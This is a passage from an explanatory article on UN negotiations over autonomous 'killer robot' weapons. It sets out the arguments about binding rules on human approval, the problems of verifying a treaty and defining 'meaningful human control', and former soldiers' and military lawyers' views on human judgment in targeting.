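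The conference ended on 21 November without settling this either. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity.

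Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. It adds that a single country can block a decision because decisions need consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel also did most to prevent negotiations at the 2021 conference, where the United States proposed a code of conduct instead.

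### Binding rules on human control

One argument for binding rules is that armies can push one another into removing people from decisions. In the example with 50 drones, a gun that waits for approval stops about 10 of them, while a gun that fires unless vetoed stops all 48 hostile ones. If one side attacks with larger and faster swarms, the other has a strong reason to stop waiting for approval. The new American doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason for going further. A voluntary code doesn't change that incentive much, because a country under pressure can drop it. Human Rights Watch argues that voluntary measures would even make widespread use easier.

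Speed is also an argument against requiring human approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants more scrutiny of these weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for military AI because it processes information faster than any human team. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot would leave a ship almost defenceless against a large salvo, and a country that obeyed the treaty could lose to one that didn't.

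This is a strong argument against compulsory approval, but the leading proposals wouldn't require it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross committee mainly want to ban weapons that target people or that people can't control, so a ship's missile defence could remain legal. ARI itself is concerned about extending autonomy from air defence to cities and ground combat, where learned software is more likely to encounter situations unlike its training.

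Checking whether anybody was obeying the treaty would be harder. The same gun might wait for approval one day and fire by itself the next, after a settings change that no satellite could detect. Inspectors could verify some other limits more easily, for example by checking whether a weapon has a mode for attacking people. Logs might show how long operators had before each shot, but armies would be reluctant to give the logs to a rival.

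The phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, also needs a definition. If it means that a person must approve each target, it rules out most close-in missile defence, but if it only requires a commander to set limits and have an off switch, it permits many weapons, including one that searches for and attacks people across a city for an hour. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is even more flexible. The experts in Geneva will have to choose more precise words before anybody can tell how much the rules would change.

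Human Rights Watch points out that other countries could avoid the consensus rule by writing a treaty through an independent process, as they did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could set stricter rules, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

### Soldiers on human judgment

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, has made such decisions himself and argues for keeping people in them. He says soldiers not only recognise objects but also infer intent, consider the context and notice how people behave toward one another. A person in a second-storey window might be hanging laundry or getting ready to shoot, and the image alone may not show which. More data would help a classifier recognise laundry, but Ramos thinks it wouldn't enable the classifier to do everything a soldier does.

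Two former military lawyers are worried about speed. Cory Simpson, who advised US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is greatly increasing how fast commanders have to observe, decide and act. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared the current American approach to sprinting with scissors. He acknowledged that a country may have to move quickly, so he objects less to using AI than to using it with so little restraint.

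People's judgment also gets worse under strain. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to errors. An exhausted operator facing the fortieth drone of the night may add little to the decision. This is a good reason to have people make the important choices earlier, when they are rested and have time, but it doesn't justify leaving those choices to the weapon.

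After the wrong shot in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it. A weapon's log could record the time, the target and the score more accurately than a man twenty hours into a firefight. But it wouldn't show whether sending the weapon there had been reasonable, so investigators would still need to find whoever sent it and ask why.
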